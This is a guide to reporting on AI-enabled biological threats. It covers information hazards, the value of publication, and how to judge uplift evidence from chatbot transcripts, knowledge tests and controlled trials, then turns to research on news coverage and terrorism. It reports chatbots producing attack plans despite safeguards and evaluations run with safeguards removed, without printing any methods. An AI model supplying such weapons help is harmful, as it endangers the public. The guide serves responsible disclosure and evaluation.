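# Reporting on AI-enabled biological threats without spreading hazardous information

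## What makes a report on biological threats hazardous

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about biology for students, doctors and laboratory scientists. Some of the same answers could help a person make or spread a disease or a toxin, so the companies that build these chatbots try to make them refuse such requests. The chatbots sometimes answer anyway. A journalist, company employee or academic who has evidence of this, such as a transcript, test results or a record of what a customer typed, has to decide whether to tell the public and how much to say. An attacker may learn something from a full account, but readers may not believe a vague one, and the fault may go unfixed if nobody reports it.

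The scientists who gave transcripts to The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) feared that news stories could guide an attacker, but they also hoped that publicity would push companies to make safer products.

### Information hazards

The usual name for the problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm itself or lets someone do harm. The definition excludes false information, such as a chatbot's confident errors, although a news story about those errors can still steer a reader towards a real idea. Calling something an information hazard does not settle how to respond to it. Bostrom thought the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits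 of knowledge can far outweigh the harm.

Bostrom's catalogue includes film spoilers and embarrassing secrets, but only part of it matters for biological threats. The clearest case is a fact that people can use directly, which he called a data hazard. If a tenant pins the code for the bicycle shed to a public noticeboard, any passer-by can open the shed. The biological equivalent would be a pathogen's genetic sequence or the exact conditions for a production step.

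An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because people who learn that something is possible may work out the method themselves. Bostrom's example was the atomic bomb. Once one country had shown that a bomb was possible, others had better reason to expect their own efforts to succeed.

Attention hazard is the harm done by pointing people to an idea that was already public but little noticed. Someone who wants to do harm must first work out which of countless methods is worth the trouble, and an article about the most dangerous one makes that choice much easier. Bostrom concluded from this that the more accurately defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more an enemy can learn from their work. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites al-Qaeda, which began a biological weapons programme because American officials seemed so worried about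 one.

A report can also give readers an example to copy, which Bostrom called a template hazard. If a school newsletter runs a photograph and a cheerful account of the leavers' prank, next year's leavers will probably try it again, copying everything from the choice of target to the hope of getting into the newsletter. Bostrom listed copycat suicides after press coverage of famous deaths under a closely related heading.

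One article about a chatbot's attack plan can carry all of these hazards. An editor who removes the quantities and sequences has dealt with the data hazard, but the article still spreads the idea, draws attention to it and provides an example.

How hazardous a report is depends on who reads it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information may be dangerous in the hands of a hostile state and harmless in those of a lone terrorist who lacks money, equipment or tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. They add that publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the only plausible attackers are a few highly skilled ones, who probably know it already. But if there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery may give most of them something they would never have worked out alone.

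Readers can cause harm without meaning to. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give careless people as much space as malicious ones in an essay on biological risk for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Their examples include an enthusiast who tries out a half-understood method and a well-meaning colleague who fills in details that the first author left out on purpose. They also warn about people whose jobs reward them for passing information on, a description that fits most journalists and many scientists.

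Biology makes the sorting harder because so much of it is dual-use, meaning that research done for good ends could also be used to do harm. A study of how a common medicine works may also show how it could fail. A frightening result may be useful for defence. Supporters of the H5N1 bird flu papers, for example, argued that the findings mattered for the surveillance of bird flu strains. Lewis and colleagues conclude that nobody can draw a clean line between harmful and innocent facts.

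### Who holds the evidence

Journalists see what a source chooses to show them, often a few transcripts picked by someone already alarmed. They can take those transcripts to outside experts but can seldom look at the company's records. They answer to their editors and readers, and vivid details make a better story.

AI companies see far more than outsiders do, because they can search customers' conversations with their models and test a model before anyone else has used it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of the model could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. An outsider could hardly have found that out, and has no way to learn whether the cases a company reports are the only ones it found.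 Companies answer to their owners, customers and regulators, and a report of misuse can make a company look vigilant or its product look dangerous.

Researchers are best placed to judge whether a set of instructions would work and how much of it was already in the literature. Lewis and colleagues observe that the universities, funders and journals they answer to mostly reward openness: funders increasingly want data in the public domain, and universities rarely grant tenure for papers that the author decided not to publish. Some funders also ask about dual-use risks, but scientists have few tools or procedures for acting on the answer. Some of the people who know most are not free to speak. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had paid to test its chatbot, told The New York Times about an attack plan the chatbot had produced, but a confidentiality agreement kept him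 from naming the product.

### What publication gains and what silence costs

The first benefit of publishing is that it puts pressure on the companies. A private letter can tell a company about a fault, but a public report also gives its customers and critics a reason to ask whether it has fixed the fault. In a recent example from outside biology, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026. It describes covert tests in which GAO staff obtained plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid from four leading chatbots. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) collected the companies' replies. Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify it, Google noted that the tests had used earlier models, and OpenAI and SpaceXAI spoke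 of continuing work on safety. The companies had to answer in public, although none of their answers shows that a fault was fixed.

Reporting can also lead to better laws, though more slowly. On the day GAO released its findings, Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, promised that one of her first hearings in January would deal with AI risks. Company reports can have the same effect. After Anthropic described its five cases, the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, used them to show how little the law required. She pointed out that the company had acted voluntarily, and found gaps in the rules on AI safety, the screening of DNA orders and risky research.

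Publication also helps people who build defences, such as vaccine developers, public health staff and firms that sell synthetic DNA, because they cannot prepare for a weakness they don't know about. In 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that software for screening DNA orders missed some dangerous sequences, and they suggested a fix at the same time.

Voters also benefit from reporting on biological threats, since they help decide how much a government spends on protection. The New York Times reported that US budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025, while the White House maintained that it was committed to keeping Americans safe. Citizens who have heard nothing about the threat cannot weigh that fall against the White House's assurance. Crawford and colleagues also argue that politicians do not fund defences against a danger the public has never heard of.

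Besides losing these gains, silence may also keep the people whose job is to intervene from learning that there was anything to look into. A July 2026 story in the Israeli daily Maariv, *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט* (roughly, "ChatGPT fell into the simplest trap"), described users who had asked chatbots about toxins and biological weapons. The companies blocked the accounts, but the authorities knew nothing about it.

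Secrecy can also cause accidents. Lewis and colleagues warn that well-meaning scientists are more likely to stumble into dangerous work if nobody has told them it is dangerous. Much of this warning happens in ordinary conversation. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student who mentioned her laboratory's plans to other students in 1972 and drew an objection that the laboratory had not thought through. They add that habitually answering every question with "information hazard" drives away newcomers, even when the material is already public. Gregory Lewis, who led the 2018 paper, disagreed in a reply to their essay. In his experience, people in the field often keep quiet for other reasons, mainly because the subject is politically sensitive and an outsider can easily alienate the officials whose support a proposal needs.

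A clumsy attempt to keep information secret may be the worst choice. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers that someone is hiding an idea will infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues see the same danger in late attempts at secrecy, because a public dispute over whether a finding should have been published draws attention to it and reveals to attackers which approach experts fear most.

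### How a chatbot differs from a library

Sceptics reasonably object that chatbots learned their biology largely from published text, so they reveal nothing a patient reader could not find. If that were the only consideration, a report about a dangerous chatbot answer would be little cause for alarm.

A library leaves more work to its reader than a chatbot does. The reader has to know which question to ask, find the right sources, tell good ones from bad, and fit together passages written for different purposes. A chatbot can do much of this in one conversation, at whatever level the user asks for, and it can answer a question the user had not thought of. Relman found that last ability the most chilling. In GAO's tests, the information in the attack plans was not new, but the chatbots put it together within hours, when the same work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO did not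 test biological attacks, which demand far more laboratory skill than the plans it obtained, so this rough measure of the time saved does not carry over directly, though the worry does. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, raises the possibility that chatbots will lower long-standing barriers to attacks with pathogens and toxins.

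The chatbot is safer than a book in that it can refuse to answer and its maker can keep a record of who asked. It also makes mistakes that a careful textbook would not. GAO's investigators found one plan with roads in the wrong place and another with a target that high walls would have hidden from view.

This matters for attention hazard. Searching used to be the hard part of finding hazardous information, and newspapers did it for their readers. That made "It was already on the internet" a fairly poor defence for a newspaper, though a fairly good one for a chatbot company. Chatbots now do the searching too, which weakens the company's defence. The newspaper's position is harder to judge, because a chatbot might anyway supply an idea the newspaper left out, if an attacker asked a close enough question.

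Researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can or will do, to find out how much difference a chatbot makes. They test what a model can do by asking it hard laboratory questions and grading the answers, and what it will do by sending it requests it should refuse and counting the refusals. A model can do well on both tests, which means it has dangerous knowledge but usually withholds it.

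Neither test measures uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the other tools they would have used. Suppose fifty beginners try to bake a soufflé with a chatbot's help and thirty succeed, while another fifty use cookbooks and a search engine and twenty-five succeed. The success rate is 60 per cent with the chatbot and 50 per cent without it, so the uplift is ten percentage points. Professional cooks might gain nothing from the chatbot, or might gain more than the beginners because they can tell which of its suggestions are good.

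High scores on a knowledge test do not guarantee much uplift. The New York Times cites one evaluation in which ChatGPT outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. It also cites research in which chatbots helped novices with certain laboratory skills but were of little use for the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. A transcript, which is what a journalist usually has, is weaker evidence than either study. It shows that a chatbot once produced a certain text, but it doesn't compare people who used a chatbot with people who tried the same thing without one.

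## Checking whether the claimed threat is real

The claim that AI can help make a biological weapon may mean that a chatbot once answered a question it should have refused, that an AI model scores well on a virology exam, or that a beginner can do laboratory work with AI that they couldn't do without it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but people sometimes publish evidence for one as though it proved another.

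### Questions to put to any claim

Reporters can start with the baseline, meaning what the AI system is supposed to be better than. The usual baseline is the internet, which Anthropic has used in its own trials, but a different baseline can give a different result. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic chose to measure uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could report a small gain every time while the total grew large. An internet baseline also needs defining, because search engines now answer with AI summaries, and researchers who want an AI-free comparison group have to switch these off.

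It also matters who the users were and what they were trying to do. Beginners and professionals may gain different amounts from using AI, and a person who can write a convincing plan may still be unable to obtain the materials or do the work. A result applies to the kind of people and task in the study, and extending it to others is a guess, even if a sensible one.

"Twice as good" might refer to the number of people who finished, to marks on a test or to an expert's rating on a short scale, so it helps to ask for the raw figures in both groups. It also helps to ask whether the researchers decided what would count as a worrying result before they had any results. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue that even a controlled study is hard to interpret without a threshold set in advance. (CBRN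 stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They also want researchers to decide beforehand who counts as a non-expert and which stages of an attack the study covers.

Results go out of date quickly, so a claim without a model name and a date is nearly useless. AI companies launched four leading models during a single laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Even the model's name may not be enough, because the same model can come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, a company report on a model's tests and safeguards, describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards for biology, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Researchers often switch safeguards off to find out the worst a model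 could do, whereas a journalist usually tries the public product. Both tests are reasonable, but a reader who confuses them will think the public product is more dangerous than it is, or that the underlying model is safer than it is.

The last thing to check is who paid for the study. AI companies run many of these tests on their own products and may want those products to look powerful, safe, or both. Groups that work on biological risk have their own reasons to find that the risk is large. These motives don't make a result wrong, but they make it useful to know who designed and graded the study and whether anyone outside could have stopped publication.

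### Transcripts and expert opinion

A chatbot transcript is the weakest evidence of uplift, though it is enough to prove that a safeguard failed at least once. To check one, a journalist needs the whole conversation, the date, the exact model, and the number of failed attempts that came before it. One or two trusted experts other than the source should then read it for errors, since a chatbot can write a fluent plan that would fail at an early step. Sharing it more widely creates more copies of the text. Even a transcript that passes these checks doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such answers.

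Experts can at least tell whether an answer is right. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to question Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could supply). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

Several of these specialists thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one noted that people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. An expert's amazement is therefore most informative when it concerns the expert's own subject, and even then there is no comparison with someone who used other tools. Most experts in the exercise could work with the model towards a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps took substantial outside expertise.

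### Written tests and the 94 per cent figure

The 94 per cent figure that The New York Times cited comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, helped to create. The test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and its makers left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question offers a set of statements, and the person or model has to pick out every true one. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. They got about 22 per cent right on average, which reflects how hard the test is and how strictly it is marked.

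In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored higher than 94 per cent of the virologists it was compared with, even on questions from their own specialities. The figure is a ranking, so it does not mean that o3 answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly or can do 94 per cent of a virologist's job. The virologists worked alone at a desk for half an hour at most, whereas in a laboratory they would have had colleagues, more time and the experiment in front of them.

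The figure is also old. Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent on the test, according to Anthropic, and the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of its four knowledge tests, this later OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had tested before. A story that presents the 94 per cent figure as today's state of the art probably understates what models know, whatever the figure implies about what people can do with them.

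Scores from different companies may be based on different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 questions that need images and uses the remaining 107, and it warns readers not to treat the result as a score on the full test. It also describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

When models did worse than experts on written tests, a company could cite a low score as a reason not to worry. METR notes that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer make that argument. But a high score doesn't prove the threat is real, because beginners may not know what to ask for, may not notice a wrong answer, and may fail in the lab even with a right one.

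### Controlled trials on a computer

A controlled trial measures uplift directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the largest detailed comparison for beginners working on computer-based ("in silico") tasks. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models.

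The researchers recruited ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, who answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with chatbots and without them. Another 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience worked on longer computing problems, usually one each, and were assigned to work either with AI or without it. The AI group could use several leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them from the first half of 2025. The comparison group could use the ordinary internet with AI search features turned off. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

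Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without chatbots to just over 17 per cent with them. On the virology test, it rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, compared with 31.0 per cent for experts. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher than beginners with chatbots, at 32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent.

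In the one set of problems where chatbots made no clear difference, both groups had received the key research paper at the outset. The group without AI scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group scored 53.4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, chatbots may help beginners largely by finding the right source, but a single task is weak evidence for that, and the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

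Chatbots working alone often outscored the people using them. In molecular biology they averaged 49.2 per cent, nearly double the assisted beginners' score, so the beginners were not using the models to their full ability. Human scores could rise without any advance in biological knowledge if people became better at using chatbots or chatbots needed less skilful questions.

According to the study's summary, 89.6 per cent of AI users reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the safeguards, but according to the results section, these participants only gave no indication of difficulty. A participant who never mentions a refusal has not reported that the safeguards were easy to beat. The virology questions, at least, had no openly hazardous content for a safeguard to catch.

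AI models also help trained biologists, at least with written plans. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology, none with a background in weapons or defence, to write a full plan for a demanding virology procedure in up to 16 hours. Graders checked the plans for 18 kinds of error, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview, with its safeguards removed, made 4.3 such errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's plans were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. Nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best one still had two of these errors. The groups were small, Anthropic was testing its own model, and it says a large gap would remain between a perfect plan and a successful experiment.

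Amazon's study, by contrast, did not confirm that a model materially helped people plan biological attacks. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at the company, recruited people with a little relevant education and had them plan fictional attacks with or without a model that had not yet been released. Experts then assessed the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some of the model's instructions earned ratings equal to an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. A model can apparently explain things as well as an expert teacher without making its user's plan more likely to work.

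### Controlled trials in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are the strongest evidence about whether beginners can carry out the work, but very few exist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief.

The research group Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either chatbots and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Each participant attempted five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with no human guidance beyond safety training. The chatbots included o3, the model behind the 94 per cent figure, and ran without the filters that block dangerous requests. The judges did not know who had used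 AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for work on biosecurity, funded the trial. Each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent). That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Chatbot users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named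 YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Before the results came out, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, forecast completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated how well beginners would do and greatly overestimated how much chatbots would help, which is a reason for caution about expert impressions in general. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

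So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have put it ahead. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The participants may also have used AI poorly, since 40 per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work.

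A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), used the participants' chatbot conversations and notebooks to find out why they had failed. In one task, people had to choose suitable materials before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. Much of the trouble came from wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

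That weakens the idea that poor manual skill explained the result, and it is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated. But Rodriguez and colleagues tested the newer models' advice without having new beginners use it in a laboratory, so their work doesn't show how many more people would have finished. Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence.

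Time is a bigger obstacle to trials like this than money. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $400,000 for the virology test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology test. It took four people more than a year. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the strongest evidence will nearly always be about a model that people no longer use.

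### Did the headlines outrun the evidence?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argued that a flurry of media stories, often featuring heads of think tanks and AI companies, had shaped policy without much science behind it. Peppin and colleagues looked at four studies of whether chatbots helped people plan an attack. One reported alarming results from a few groups of students using chatbots, but it had no comparison group. A RAND study with 45 people and an OpenAI study with 100 compared chatbots with the internet and found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for anyone to judge the claim. Peppin and colleagues added that getting information is only an early stage of an attack, and that no study had connected better information with success at the later stages.

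It was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, with one weakness. A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one, as the laboratory trial later illustrated. The lead author worked at Cohere, which builds AI models, although others came from universities and independent institutes. By the time Peppin and colleagues published the final version in June 2025, o3 had outscored most virologists on the written test, but the four studies in their table still covered models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.

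Later results have overturned one part of the argument, the claim that no study with an internet comparison finds anything significant. Beginners with chatbots now clearly outperform beginners with the internet on hard computer-based biology problems, and biologists with doctorates write better plans with a strong model than without one. In a September 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment, MCNAIR noted that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training who want known chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR urged the company to run more trials with people and to commission independent assessments.

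The rest of Peppin and colleagues' argument has held up better. The big laboratory trial found no significant gain in finished work, Amazon's study confirmed no significant gain in biological planning, and the stages of an attack beyond laboratory work remain almost unstudied. Their insistence on a proper baseline has also held up, and all the 2026 trials have one.

### Checking one claim

Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with chatbots were "4.16 times more accurate" than beginners without them. This claim could easily become a headline, so it makes a good test case.

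The range that the researchers print beside 4.16 is for an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in each group. Five right answers for 95 wrong gives odds of 0.053, and 17 right for 83 wrong gives odds of 0.205. Dividing the second by the first gives about 3.9, close enough to 4.16 for rounding to explain the gap. Most readers, however, will take "times more accurate" to mean the share of correct answers, and 17 per cent is about 3.4 times 5 per cent. The uplift in that share is 12 percentage points.

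A headline saying that AI makes amateurs four times better at building bioweapons would get the arithmetic wrong and misdescribe the study, in which participants answered exam questions and wrote code but did no laboratory work. It would also be a mistake to take comfort from the chatbot users getting 83 per cent of the answers wrong. On the virology test, experts got 78 per cent wrong, and the chatbot users did better than the experts. The models also date from 2025, and often scored higher on their own than when beginners used them.

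A careful writer could say that beginners using chatbots from 2025 got about 17 per cent of hard written and computing problems in biology right, compared with 5 per cent for beginners with only the internet, and that nobody tested whether either group could do the laboratory work.

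## How news coverage affects attackers

Biological attacks are too rare for researchers to measure directly how news coverage affects potential attackers. They have instead studied more frequent kinds of violence, mainly conventional terrorism, aircraft hijackings and mass shootings.

### Why publicity might encourage attacks

Most terrorists have little interest in their particular victims. They want to frighten a much larger number of people, spread a message and win recruits, and they need news coverage to do it. The economist Michael Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, gives a reason why coverage of one attack might encourage another. Once reporters are in place and readers know the story, a group can expect more attention for a second attack than it got for the first, so it has more reason to attack again than a group whose first attack went unreported.

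Someone who already wants to hurt people can see an attack on the news and copy its method, kind of target or timing, without belonging to an organisation or having a cause. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, draws on work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who concluded that offenders take instructions from the media more than motives. On that view, a news report seldom turns a peaceful person into a killer, but it can steer a person who is already dangerous. Coverage that steered such a person towards biological weapons would be an attention hazard.

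### Why the effect is hard to prove

Attacks cause coverage, so the two rise and fall together whether or not coverage causes attacks. Other events can also drive both. Jetter's example is a video in which Osama bin Laden announces a wave of attacks. Newspapers report the video, the attacks follow, and the reporting looks like the cause even though al-Qaeda had already planned them. If governments instead tighten security after the video, heavy coverage will come before a quiet week, which may hide a real effect of coverage on attacks.

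Resemblance between two crimes is even weaker evidence that one inspired the other. Mohiyeddini describes the trial of Andrea Yates, a Texas woman who drowned her five children in 2001. A prosecution expert testified that a television drama had recently shown a mother drowning her children and escaping conviction, and prosecutors suggested that Yates had copied it, but no such episode existed. An appeal court overturned her conviction in 2005, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

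Early statistical work on terrorism tested whether past news coverage and past attacks together predicted future attacks better than past attacks alone. Statisticians call this relationship Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that coverage causes attacks. According to Jetter, a 1992 study found no such relationship, but a 2007 study that used monthly counts of the word "terrorism" in The New York Times found one.

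### Jetter's study of 201 countries

Jetter used the Global Terrorism Database, a University of Maryland list of more than 113,000 attacks between 1970 and 2012. He left out attacks in the United States and grouped the rest by country and day, which gave him 61,132 attack days in 201 countries. For each attack day, he counted the attacks in the same country over the following seven days. The average was five and the median was two.

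To measure attention, he counted the New York Times articles that mentioned the country's name on the day of the attack and subtracted the country's usual daily number. Searching for the word "terrorism" would have missed articles that used only words like "bombing" or "shooting". On an average attack day, the newspaper ran about one more article than usual.

Jetter found that more articles went with more attacks, but some countries have both more terrorism and more news. When he compared each country with itself over time, the link almost vanished. One extra attack was associated with more than 20 extra articles, and even that small effect could have been chance. This result alone would suggest that coverage made no difference, but Jetter investigated further.

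Instead he used a method called instrumental variables. Suppose a café owner wants to know whether a busker outside brings in customers. The busker prefers busy days, so comparing days with and without music would prove little. But the busker's train is sometimes cancelled for reasons unrelated to the café. If the café sells less on those days, the missing music is a good explanation. The method fails if customers take the same train, because the cancellation could then reduce sales by keeping them away.

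Jetter used natural disasters in the United States to isolate the effect of news coverage on terrorism. A storm in Tennessee takes up space in The New York Times that might have gone to a bombing in Iraq, but it is unlikely to affect Iraqi militants in any other way. He used only disasters that lasted a single day, so that attackers could not anticipate them and plan around them. On days when terrorists struck elsewhere, there were 321 such disasters, which affected 1,541 of his attack days, or 2.5 per cent.

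Jetter estimated the size of the effect by dividing the difference in later attacks by the difference in coverage. On attack days without an American disaster, the newspaper ran 1.03 more articles than usual about the country attacked, and 5.04 attacks followed there within a week. On disaster days, the figures were 0.37 articles and 3.84 attacks. So 0.66 fewer articles went with 1.2 fewer attacks, or about 1.8 attacks per article. After Jetter controlled for the country, the season, the kind of attack, the number of victims and the violence of the previous week, the differences shrank to about 0.36 articles and almost half an attack, or roughly 1.4 attacks per article. At the average death toll, he estimated that one extra article led to about three casualties.

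The effect levelled off after 11 to 14 days. As a check, Jetter tested whether coverage predicted attacks in the days before it appeared, and found that it did not.

### Television and al-Qaeda

*Terrorism and the Media* (Jetter, 2017) measures news coverage of a single group, al-Qaeda, which is a less crude measure of attention to terrorists than counting every article that names a country. Jetter counted 1,849 attacks by al-Qaeda and organisations using its name between 12 September 2001 and the end of 2015, most of them in Yemen and Iraq. He then calculated how much of the news on five American television networks mentioned the group or its leader. The networks gave al-Qaeda more airtime than China and Russia combined.

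One study used disaster deaths worldwide as an outside influence on news coverage. When more people died, CNN, NBC, CBS and Fox News spent less time on al-Qaeda, and fewer al-Qaeda attacks followed. One minute of coverage in a half-hour programme led to about one more attack in the next week. Taken literally, the results mean that television coverage caused between 40 and 80 per cent of the group's attacks in an average week, which is surprisingly high for organisations that were fighting wars in Yemen and Iraq for their own reasons.

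The method worked better for some networks than for others. Disaster deaths had no clear effect on ABC's coverage, so Jetter could draw no conclusion about that network, and their effect on CBS's coverage was fairly weak. When he reran the analysis with only one day from each week, the method worked for ABC but failed for CNN.

*The inadvertent consequences of al-Qaeda news coverage* (Jetter, 2019), the published version, adds The New York Times and The Washington Post and drops ABC. Jetter estimates that average coverage led to 0.2 to 0.3 extra attacks a day over the next one to four weeks, and finds similar results for the Arabic broadcaster Al Jazeera. The increase came from attacks in Iraq and types of attack that are easy to plan. Coverage also led more people to search online for al-Qaeda and its magazine, though Jetter warns that these searches may reflect curiosity rather than sympathy.

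### How well the findings hold up

Jetter's conclusion depends on disasters affecting attackers only through the news. The study found no drop in attacks on the day of an American disaster or the day before, which suggests that terrorists neither foresaw disasters nor reacted to them at once. By contrast, worldwide attacks fell from 7.9 to 6.4 a day during the football World Cup, whose dates are known in advance. The database relies heavily on press reports, so a disaster might have kept some attacks out of the record. Jetter looked for such gaps around disaster days and found none.

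The figure of 1.4 has a different problem. A big storm pushes foreign violence out of The New York Times, but also off television and out of other newspapers. The calculation attributes the whole effect to the Times, the only newspaper Jetter measured, so the figure is better read as the effect of a general drop in attention, expressed per Times article. An editor who held back a single story shouldn't expect to prevent one or two attacks.

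Jetter chose The New York Times because other news organisations follow its lead and because earlier studies had used it. The results held when he left out the Americas or Europe. But many of the articles he counted may have had little to do with terrorism. The newspaper ran 0.61 more articles than usual about the country on the day before an attack, compared with 1.02 more on the day of the attack.

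Attackers may simply wait for a quieter news day, in which case attacks should rebound later. In the worldwide study, Jetter found no rebound for up to 60 days. Attacks stayed slightly below normal, though the difference could be chance. In the al-Qaeda study, the estimated effect of one day's coverage kept growing for two months, which Jetter takes as evidence that attacks were not merely delayed. This growth is also a little suspicious, because a single day of television news should fade from memory. Coverage on one day may have led to more coverage on later days, which Jetter shows does happen, or the method may have picked up some slower change that he did not measure.

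The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because the same economist used similar methods and the same list of attacks in both. Beckmann, Dewenter and Thomas (2017), in *Can News Draw Blood?*, provide a more independent check, although their attacks came from the same list. They had people classify almost 1.8 million items from nine television news programmes in three countries, from 2001 to 2013, and calculated the share of news about terrorism. They then ran the forecasting test, but had no outside event to separate cause from coincidence.

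In Beckmann and colleagues' weekly figures, heavier coverage did not predict more attacks at any point up to 12 weeks, which conflicts with Jetter's finding of an effect within days. It did predict more deaths. In the monthly figures, it also predicted more attacks when they looked back three months or more, though that result only just passed a lenient statistical test. They suggest that terrorist groups compete for attention by being deadlier at first, and need time to organise additional attacks. They combined attacks from around the world, which could easily hide a short-lived rise in one country. Jetter's comparison within countries is better suited to finding such a rise, but the disagreement is still a reason to treat his one-week figure as uncertain.

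These studies reveal little about what the stories contained. Hoffman (2025), in *The Terrorism News Beat*, analysed terrorism reporting in leading American newspapers from 1997 to 2014. He found that most of it was sober and that it dealt more with government responses than with threats and attacks. He criticises researchers, including Jetter, for considering only coverage of threats and attacks. A story about a trial or a new screening programme may affect attackers differently from pictures of a bombed market. Jetter himself called for research on how the media report terrorism, as well as how much.

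### Hijackings and mass shootings

Aircraft hijacking offers some of the clearest evidence that attackers copy a type of attack. *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking*, a 1986 paper by the sociologist Robert Holden, covers attempts between 1968 and 1972. Successful hijackings in the United States led to more attempts of the same type, whether the hijacker wanted to reach another country or collect a ransom, but failed hijackings did not. After a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with a ransom in 1971, several others tried the same method within a year.

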